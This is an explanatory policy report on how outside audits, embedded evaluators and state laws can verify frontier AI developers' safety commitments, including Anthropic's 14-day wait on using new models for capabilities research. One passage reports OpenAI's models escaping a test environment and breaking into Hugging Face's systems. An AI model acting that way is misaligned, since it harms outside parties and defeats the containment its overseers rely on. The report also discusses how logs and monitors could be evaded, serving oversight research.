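The federal bill would give the government strong powers to demand information, but officials would need to know which company had a model worth asking about before they could use them. New York's register partly solves this problem by identifying the developers. It does not list their internal models, so officials would still have to work out what to ask.

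### What an audit can establish

An auditor can test a developer's claims against evidence that the public never sees. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how much confidence an audit justifies.

| Level and confidence | Time | Typical access | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Usually a few weeks | Several versions of a model through a software interface, some internal documents and a few interviews | $300,000 to $600,000 |
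| AAL-2, moderate | Months | More of the model's workings, samples of logs, records of computing use, and interviews across the company | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years, with continuous monitoring | Full access to all models, and authority to examine any system, process or decision | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The same, plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and short-notice inspections by several independently selected teams | Several million dollars a year |

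AAL-3 is the lowest level at which an audit should detect most deliberate false statements. At AAL-1, auditors largely accept what the company tells them. At AAL-2, they can expose carelessness and selectively reported results, but they assume the company is not actively deceiving them. AAL-4 is the only level designed for a company that is trying to deceive its auditors, though a new method of evasion or compromised hardware could still defeat the checks.

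Suppose a developer falsely states that it has not secretly carried out a large training run. An AAL-1 auditor would receive a written assurance. An AAL-2 auditor might check a sample of computing records, which could miss the run. An AAL-3 auditor would compare the statement with a full account of the company's computing use and would probably find the discrepancy, unless someone had tampered with the monitoring. An AAL-4 auditor would also test whether the hardware and records were genuine.

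A clean audit is more reassuring when the audit had a better chance of finding a problem. Similarly, a company's silence about a promise is stronger evidence that it broke the promise when most companies that kept it would publish proof. If a statement has a 20 per cent chance of being false, a clean result from an audit that would catch one false statement in ten lowers that chance to about 18 per cent. If the audit would catch eight in ten, the chance falls to about 5 per cent. These detection rates are invented, but they show why a company should not advertise a clean AAL-1 audit as proof of honesty.

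An audit can also mislead if it examines the wrong system. A developer's public chatbot may have excellent controls while an internal model has wider permissions and weaker controls. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole organisation, including how it allocates computing power and makes decisions. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. That is a realistic starting point, but the audits most companies could buy soon would not reliably detect whether a developer was lying.

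In January 2026, they thought AAL-3 might become feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if serious investment began soon. AAL-4 would need several methods from the cryptographic work described earlier, such as hardware attestation and tamper-evident logs.

Cost is a weak objection to outside audits of the largest developers. Even a $1 million audit would cost only 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company that earns $500 million. The same audit would take a much larger share of a small developer's revenue, which is one reason to match the level of audit to the risk.

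Independence is a more serious problem, because the company being audited usually pays the auditor. Even an auditor whose fee does not depend on the result may go easy on a client in the hope of being hired again. Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit firms avoid depending on one client for their revenue, separate audits from consulting, and make staff wait before moving between auditors and developers.

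Strict conflict-of-interest rules can also exclude the people who know most, because many experts on frontier AI own shares in the companies that build it. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in the company they audit, but would let other team members hold them if they disclosed it. This compromise makes sense while experts are scarce, although disclosure doesn't remove the conflict of interest.

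### Evaluators inside the company

Outside evaluators usually test frontier models through a software interface before release, so they learn little about how the developer uses the model internally. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) examines how evaluators could work inside the company instead.

| Design choice | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
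| Access | Systems, staff and documents, to varying depths | The same access as the company's own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers, with a specific reason for any refusal |
| Duration | A fixed period, an open-ended review or a continuous presence | A continuous presence, with extra investigations after serious incidents |
| Publication | Nothing, a statement that a review took place, a summary or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every three months |
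| Redaction | Anything from a few sensitive details to the entire findings | Sensitive details only, with a note from the evaluators if a redaction affects their conclusions |
| Escalation | No formal route, a senior safety employee, the board or a government body | A named senior employee, then the board for serious or unresolved concerns, with a route to government later |

Interviews, systems and documents are most useful when evaluators can compare them. For example, if a policy requires human approval, evaluators can ask engineers whether they follow it and then look for the approvals. Continuous access also makes it harder for a company to make itself look good just for the day of a visit.

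Other industries use resident inspectors. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two at each nuclear plant, and federal bank examiners are continuously present at the largest US banks. These inspectors have legal authority, whereas an AI evaluator has only the rights granted by a contract.

METR carried out the first pilot at Anthropic in March 2026. One METR employee spent three weeks there and examined only part of the company's internal monitoring. Anthropic took less than a day to fix one of the faults METR found. This was a good response, but METR's public report described no procedure to follow if Anthropic refused to act.

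The other pilot was an investigation at OpenAI in July and August 2026, after OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A small team from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, planned to spend two days on site but needed six. The evaluators could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They had to delegate much of the analysis to often unreliable AI agents, at a cost of about $400,000.

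About 10 per cent of the agents' activity was also missing from the transcripts. The publication terms allowed OpenAI to redact any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the review. The evaluators published a detailed report, but those terms would have let OpenAI remove much of an unfavourable one.

In a later, longer engagement, one employee from METR and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks examining OpenAI's internal monitoring, according to METR, which published the results on 22 October 2026.

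### What Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". Their job would include checking whether the company kept its safety commitments and reporting incidents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* adds that Anthropic would give them desks, laptops and permissions like those of its own risk assessors. The company could redact confidential information, but not findings just because they were unfavourable. OpenAI's Sam Altman then also promised employee-like access, although only Amodei had explicitly committed to a continuing arrangement.

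Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive this access and would publish its risk assessments. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. That is a major improvement on one person for three weeks. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, and with the consulting firm Accenture. It was in early talks with Hugging Face.

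Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for embedded evaluations, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic acknowledged in the announcement that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Anthropic will pay Accenture while admitting that pooled or government funding would be better.

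Anthropic accepts that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess. But Accenture also helps businesses adopt AI, so it may have commercial reasons to stay on good terms with a leading developer. Pooled funding would weaken that incentive, especially if someone other than the developer chose the evaluator.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) answers the title question with a flat no. The essay quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. SE Gyges also argues that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has.

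METR cannot order Anthropic to stop a training run, as a regulator might, even if its evaluators are called independent. It can still make it riskier for Anthropic to make a false statement, because six people with access to staff and records may discover it and publish what they find. Anthropic could end the arrangement, but doing so after a dispute would look suspicious. The check therefore depends on METR's willingness to embarrass people its staff may know socially.

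Confidentiality is also a concern. Evaluators may overhear plans unrelated to their work, and a careless one could take valuable knowledge to a competitor. Developers can restrict which documents leave the building and require a waiting period before an evaluator joins a rival. An evaluator bound by a waiting period could be less of a risk than an employee who is free to join a rival immediately.

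A developer that invites outside evaluators may also create evidence that can be used against it in lawsuits. A US court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. A competitor that refuses evaluators avoids this risk, which is a good argument for making outside evaluations compulsory for every leading developer.

There may be too few qualified evaluators. Placing six at each of the nine companies in the AI Safety Index would take 54 people, and more if they rotate to avoid becoming too close to their hosts. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports doubts about the maturity of the science and the independence of the field. New funding can pay to train more evaluators, but they will need time to gain experience.

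### Which promises state laws can enforce

The 2026 White House accord calls for outside auditors or evaluators but has no penalty. California's SB 53 has a penalty, as will New York's RAISE Act when it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws place their main duties on developers that build the most powerful models and have annual revenue above $500 million.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
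|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Required, with an annual review | Required, with an annual review |
| False statements | Forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework | The attorney general can sue over false statements |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
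| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Annual outside audit | Not required | Not required |

Illinois's SB 315 is similar and also takes effect at the start of 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). It will require large developers to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they use outside assessors. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), calls SB 315 the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

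California makes developers' voluntary statements enforceable mainly through two duties. A large developer must follow the framework it publishes, so its promises there become legal obligations, and it must not make false statements about whether it is following the framework. California also sets deadlines for reporting incidents, which give the state information it can compare with the company's promises.

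Both duties are weaker when the company's wording is vague. California exempts a company's false statements if they were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI argued that its framework did not require the safeguards its critics expected. A court that found the text ambiguous might accept OpenAI's reading, even if most readers had understood the promise differently.

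California also lets companies weaken their promises. A developer that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and justify the change. The public can then see what the company has dropped, but the state cannot enforce the old version against later conduct.

The fines are small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine is less than one day's revenue for a developer that makes $500 million a year. If breaking a promise let that developer release a model early and gain $5 million, one such fine would not deter it, even if detection were certain. Fines for several violations could add up, and a public finding of dishonesty might cost far more in lost customers than the fine.

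Illinois's audits could improve the chance of detecting violations, which the other two laws leave largely to incident reports, state investigators and insiders. California protects certain employees who report safety concerns, but the RAISE Act has no equivalent protection, according to Kwon and Casper. However, the Illinois audit covers only whether a developer complies with the law, not whether its models are safe. Its value will also depend on how thorough it is. A review like AAL-1's, with a few weeks of interviews and document checks, would probably miss a deliberate lie, though it would satisfy an honest company's customers.

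In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) now proposes legislation requiring embedded evaluators as well as testing and audits. Until such a law passes, a developer can make its own promise easier to enforce in California by moving it from an essay or interview into its published framework and wording it precisely enough that someone else could prove a breach.

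## Testing a developer's 14-day limit on its own use of new models

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that after Anthropic trains a model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", it will wait 14 days before using that model for "research aimed at improving the capabilities" of later ones. The mathematician Häggström (2026) quotes the announcement in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. Like a workplace AI policy, the limit allows staff to use the tool, but not for one particular purpose.

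Amodei wants to slow *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI models help to build better AI models. The 14-day wait stops a new model from starting work on its successor immediately. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the wait is an experiment and may grow longer.

### What the wording leaves open

News reports already differ on what the promise covers. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) describes a wait before Anthropic uses a new model "to help build its successors", which would include almost any contribution. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes a delay before it uses new models "to train future models", which could leave out most research. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for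 AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) stays closer to the original promise.

It is also unclear when training ends. A model first goes through pretraining, in which it learns to predict text, and then through further stages that teach it to follow instructions and solve problems. Suppose pretraining ends on 1 March and the last stage ends on 20 April. If the 14 days start on 1 March, the wait ends on 15 March, before the finished model exists. If they start on 20 April, the wait lasts until 4 May, but the wording doesn't stop researchers from using a nearly finished version in early April. The later date fits the aim of the promise better if Anthropic also restricts unfinished versions.

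A developer could shorten the wait by claiming that training ended earlier than it did. To rule this out, it could send a hash of the finished weights to an outside timestamping service and start the wait from that timestamp. The hash can't be calculated before the weights exist, so the timestamp can't be earlier than the end of training.

The phrase "advances the frontier" doesn't specify whose frontier. A model might beat Anthropic's previous best but trail a competitor's, as could also happen under the 2023 White House commitments. Small updates could also avoid the wait. If a model counts only when it scores at least five points higher than its predecessor on an agreed test, ten updates of two points each would add 20 points without triggering a wait. Anthropic could prevent this by comparing each version with the last model that went through a wait.

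Even an evaluator with inside access may disagree with a developer about which models cross a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

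### Work that serves both safety and capabilities

The words "aimed at" are the hardest part of the promise to audit. They forbid one purpose and permit the rest, like the rule "not for marketing" in the medical records example. An auditor can clear work that could not have improved a future model, such as translating a press release, but will struggle to prove that an engineer had the forbidden aim.

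The word "research" is also open to interpretation. In the essay, Amodei notes that AI companies have for years used models to write data-filtering code and to make calculations on their chips more efficient. Both can help produce a better model, but a company could call them routine engineering rather than research.

Suppose that on the fifth day of the 14-day wait, a safety researcher asks the new model to fix a bug in the software that schedules experiments. The safety team needs the fix to test the model for deception. The team developing future models uses the same software, and the fix lets it run 5 per cent more experiments. The restriction's wording appears to permit the work because the researcher's aim was safety, even though the fix also speeds up capabilities research.

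Anthropic could restrict where the results of such work go. The safety team could use the repair at once in its own copy of the software, and Anthropic would keep it out of the shared copy until the wait ended. The code history would show whether it had done so. This would be better than classifying work by its declared aim, which would let the label on a task decide whether it was allowed, or forbidding anything that might help a capabilities team, which would block many useful safety repairs. Urgent security repairs would need an exception, which the company could log and explain afterwards.

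The same rule should apply to data. If the new model writes 10,000 test conversations for a safety study, Anthropic could later train another model on them. An auditor who looked only at the study's original purpose would miss the later training.

Employees' job titles are a poor guide to what they are using a model for, especially now. Constantin reports that more than 100 technical staff, including several of Anthropic's most senior capabilities leads, are moving to alignment, security and safeguards work. This is good for safety research, but these people also know best how to turn a safety finding into a more capable model.

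### What evidence could reveal a breach

METR studied how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, so its work gives some idea of what an embedded evaluator can see. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the study ran for 11 weeks, up to 29 October, and took the equivalent of two to three full-time METR employees. The evaluators reviewed internal data and held about 15 interviews. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that they did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

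| Evidence | What it can show | What METR reportedly saw in its study |
|---|---|---|
| Model access records | Use: which people and programs called the model, and when. Content too, if Anthropic keeps the text | Data on AI use, which may not have included individual records |
| Job and computing records | Use: which chips ran the model, and for how long. A project label may give a clue to purpose | Data on computing power used for training |
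| Code changes | Content: what changed and where it went. Purpose only by inference | No reported review of code changes |
| Staff interviews | Use, content and purpose, as far as staff are truthful and remember | About 15 interviews, and employee surveys |
| Whistleblowers | Use, content and purpose, including what managers hide | Depends on someone coming forward |

The six METR employees who began work under the October arrangement may see more. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that they have company equipment and can use internal tools. Anthropic does not appear to have published a list of the logs they can read.

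Access records would be the most useful evidence. If only safety testers called the new model during the wait, an auditor would have far fewer purposes to investigate. The auditor could also compare the access records with the computing records. If chips ran the model for 500 hours but the access records accounted for only 450, someone would have to explain the other 50. The comparison would be stronger if different teams kept the two sets of records, because both teams would then have to cooperate to give a false account.

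Outsiders could not detect a breach from the speed of Anthropic's progress. METR estimates that scores on a broad index of capabilities have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, but other ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Fourteen days are about 4 per cent of a year, so the effect of one breach would be too small to detect given that uncertainty.

The 14-day wait could end before the public knew it had begun. Anthropic's scaling policy requires the company to update its risk analysis within 30 days of creating an internal model, according to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the policy. Evaluators would often have to check compliance after the wait, so Anthropic would need to keep the records well beyond the 14 days.

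In general terms, Anthropic expects embedded evaluators to check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Amodei's proposed law would also have them verify that safety practices "operate as described". But the passage that sets out the 14-day wait does not specify an evaluator, records or a penalty, and it includes no promise to announce when a wait begins or ends.

Checking the wait would also expand embedded evaluators' main work. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators start by examining the monitoring and permissions of internal AI agents and the alignment of the models. The researchers suggest adding compliance with "potential future pacing commitments" later. Anthropic's promise has made that addition more urgent.

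### Why some limits are easier to check

Scher lists 28 ways to support or verify restrictions on AI research under an international agreement, many of which would also work inside one company. Scher thinks the most promising ones for organisations that verifiers already know about are automated code review and monitoring of what AI models are asked to do. An option that takes less effort is to have at least five employees from different divisions sign a statement that no forbidden research is under way. This is still self-attestation, and Scher expects it to fail against a highly competent violator, but a false statement would require several people to lie.

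Scher explains that the definition of a restriction affects how easily it can be enforced. Software may be able to detect whether a chip is training a model or running a finished one. Most realistic definitions of forbidden research are harder to enforce with software, because permitted and forbidden experiments can use chips in similar ways. Scher does not rank computing quotas against limits on research topics.

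| Limit during the 14 days | What a checker would need | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses the new model | Complete access records | Prevents safety testing |
| Only named safety and security teams use it | Access records and a staff list | A named team could do capabilities work |
| The model gets a fixed amount of computing power | Computing records or meter readings | Important research may need very little |
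| Nobody uses it for a named topic, such as new training methods | Prompts, code and expert judgement | Experts may disagree about the topic's boundary |
| Nobody uses it for research aimed at better capabilities | The same evidence, and evidence of intent | The same work can serve several aims |

Suppose a developer with 100,000 chips lets a new model use at most 1 per cent of their time during the 14-day wait, or 336,000 of 33.6 million chip-hours. An auditor could check the total chip-hours used without reading any prompts. But that quota is enough to run 1,000 chips continuously for the whole wait, and developers have made many past improvements in training methods with fewer than eight chips. A quota therefore limits the amount of research much better than it limits the topic.

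Other proposals would limit all of a developer's research computing, whichever model it used. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* suggests a hard cap on the total, a progressive tax below the cap, and a separate limit on individual training runs to make evasion harder. Someone would still have to check that the developer had not recorded research as customer service. Johnson reports that Amodei is open to computing limits but prefers to block new models that lack matching safeguards, because this rewards companies for making their technology safer.

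Anthropic has already used software to restrict AI research by its customers. In June 2026 it withdrew a policy that covertly limited the use of Claude Fable 5 for such work, according to Goldman (2026). Under the visible limit that replaced it, flagged requests would go to an older model, Opus 4.8, and users would see this every time, according to a company statement quoted by Willison (2026).

Anthropic could apply a similar filter to its own staff during the 14 days, which would turn part of the promise into a verifiable control. But alignment research is also AI research, so the filter would often block work that the promise allows. Anthropic acknowledged that its hidden filter could target requests more narrowly, with very few false positives. Scher thinks a developer could fairly easily add AI research to the uses its classifiers detect, but would find it much harder to prove to outsiders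 that the classifiers cover everything.

A checkable version of the promise could combine the best features of these limits. The 14 days would start when an outside service timestamped the finished weights. During that time, only listed safety and security teams could call the model, and nothing it wrote could enter the systems that train later models, except for logged emergency repairs. METR would compare the access, computing and code records. One confirmed call from an unlisted team would count as a breach.

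### Whether 14 days is long enough

Amodei's proposed law would set a much longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a developer could use a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to enhance the capabilities of later models. A qualified government agency could extend the wait substantially.

This wording depends on the effect of the work, whereas Anthropic's promise depends on its aim. The safety researcher who repaired the shared software might therefore keep the promise but break such a law. An investigator would not have to prove intent, but the law would need an exception for minor or accidental benefits. It would also need to define "significantly", or developers could avoid the wait by making frequent small updates.

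*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives median estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, of how much time each measure would gain.

| Measure | Delay before AI can fully automate AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for each new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60-to-90-day wait for each new model | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

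A 14-day wait can add up to a longer delay because it applies to each new model. The estimates are highly uncertain. Those for the longer wait assume it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which Lifland calls generous. If developers could exempt small updates, the total delay would be shorter.

The group expects much less from Anthropic's decision to postpone pretraining of its next models by at least six weeks. It estimates that this will delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days because other research continues, although Lifland thinks the figure is slightly higher. Amodei called the same delay "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both views can be right, since six weeks may erase much of a company's lead but barely change when the technology arrives.

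Häggström considers the 14-day wait hopelessly short. If the most dangerous stage of development takes six generations of models, the waits add up to 84 days. That figure assumes that researchers make no progress during the waits, but they could keep working with the previous model and prepare experiments to run with the new one on the fifteenth day. Häggström wants Anthropic to stop, whatever its competitors do.

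Amodei rejects a complete stop as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. This does not explain why the wait should be 14 days. The Straits Times attributes the gap between Anthropic's wait and Amodei's recommendation to competition and pressure from investors. Lifland also wants a longer wait, but sees some value in practising the method. The practice would be more useful if evaluators tested the records at the same time, because any longer wait would depend on those records.

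### What carries over from workplaces

Vague rules cause problems in both settings. In the Beijing case, the insurance company lost partly because no rule expressly barred outside AI tools. Over a third of the surveyed reviewers under ICML's permissive policy admitted to a use it forbade. The boundary between safety and capabilities research is harder to draw than the boundaries in ICML's policy, so some of Anthropic's engineers would probably cross it by accident.

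The temptation to save time also applies to AI developers. If a new model lets a team work 20 per cent faster than the old one, the team loses 2.8 days of work by doing without it for 14 days. METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration in Anthropic's progress, so the company gives up something valuable by waiting. In workplace surveys, senior staff reported the most unapproved AI use. At an AI developer, senior staff may also decide which models the limit covers and when the 14 days begin.

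A developer's logs could miss activity on an extra copy of the weights or a small cluster outside the main system, just as an employer's logs miss activity on private phones. Even an honest company can have gaps in its records, like those in the transcripts of the Hugging Face incident.

A developer still has a better chance of keeping a complete log. A frontier model normally runs on computers that the developer owns or rents, and if its security holds, employees cannot take the weights home. Far fewer people are also involved. Scher estimates that perhaps tens of thousands of researchers worldwide are relevant to frontier development, and only some of them work for any one company. Evaluators could interview a large share of the people who used a new model in its first two weeks.

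AI agents do much of the work inside a developer, and Scher notes that intensive monitoring of AI systems raises fewer legal and ethical objections than monitoring people. This makes detailed logging easier to justify. But one instruction could set thousands of agents to work on forbidden research, and probably none of them would report it to a journalist.

An employer can often tolerate a few missed violations while it improves its policy, but a developer may not be able to, because a single project could use a new model to make an important advance. A random sample would probably miss that project, so the developer would need to scan all of the model's use during the 14-day wait.

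The greatest difference is who controls the evidence. A company investigating an employee usually holds logs the employee cannot edit, whereas Anthropic holds the logs of its own conduct and decides much of what the public learns from them. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Amodei conceding in September, about the company's safety reports, that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

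Embedded evaluators reduce this control but don't end it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. That concern is legitimate and would arise in any check of the 14-day wait, because the records would describe Anthropic's most valuable research. But METR was free to publish its main conclusions and disclose whether they depended on redacted material. In a check of the wait, it could report whether an unlisted team had called a new model during those 14 days without describing what anyone had asked the model to do.
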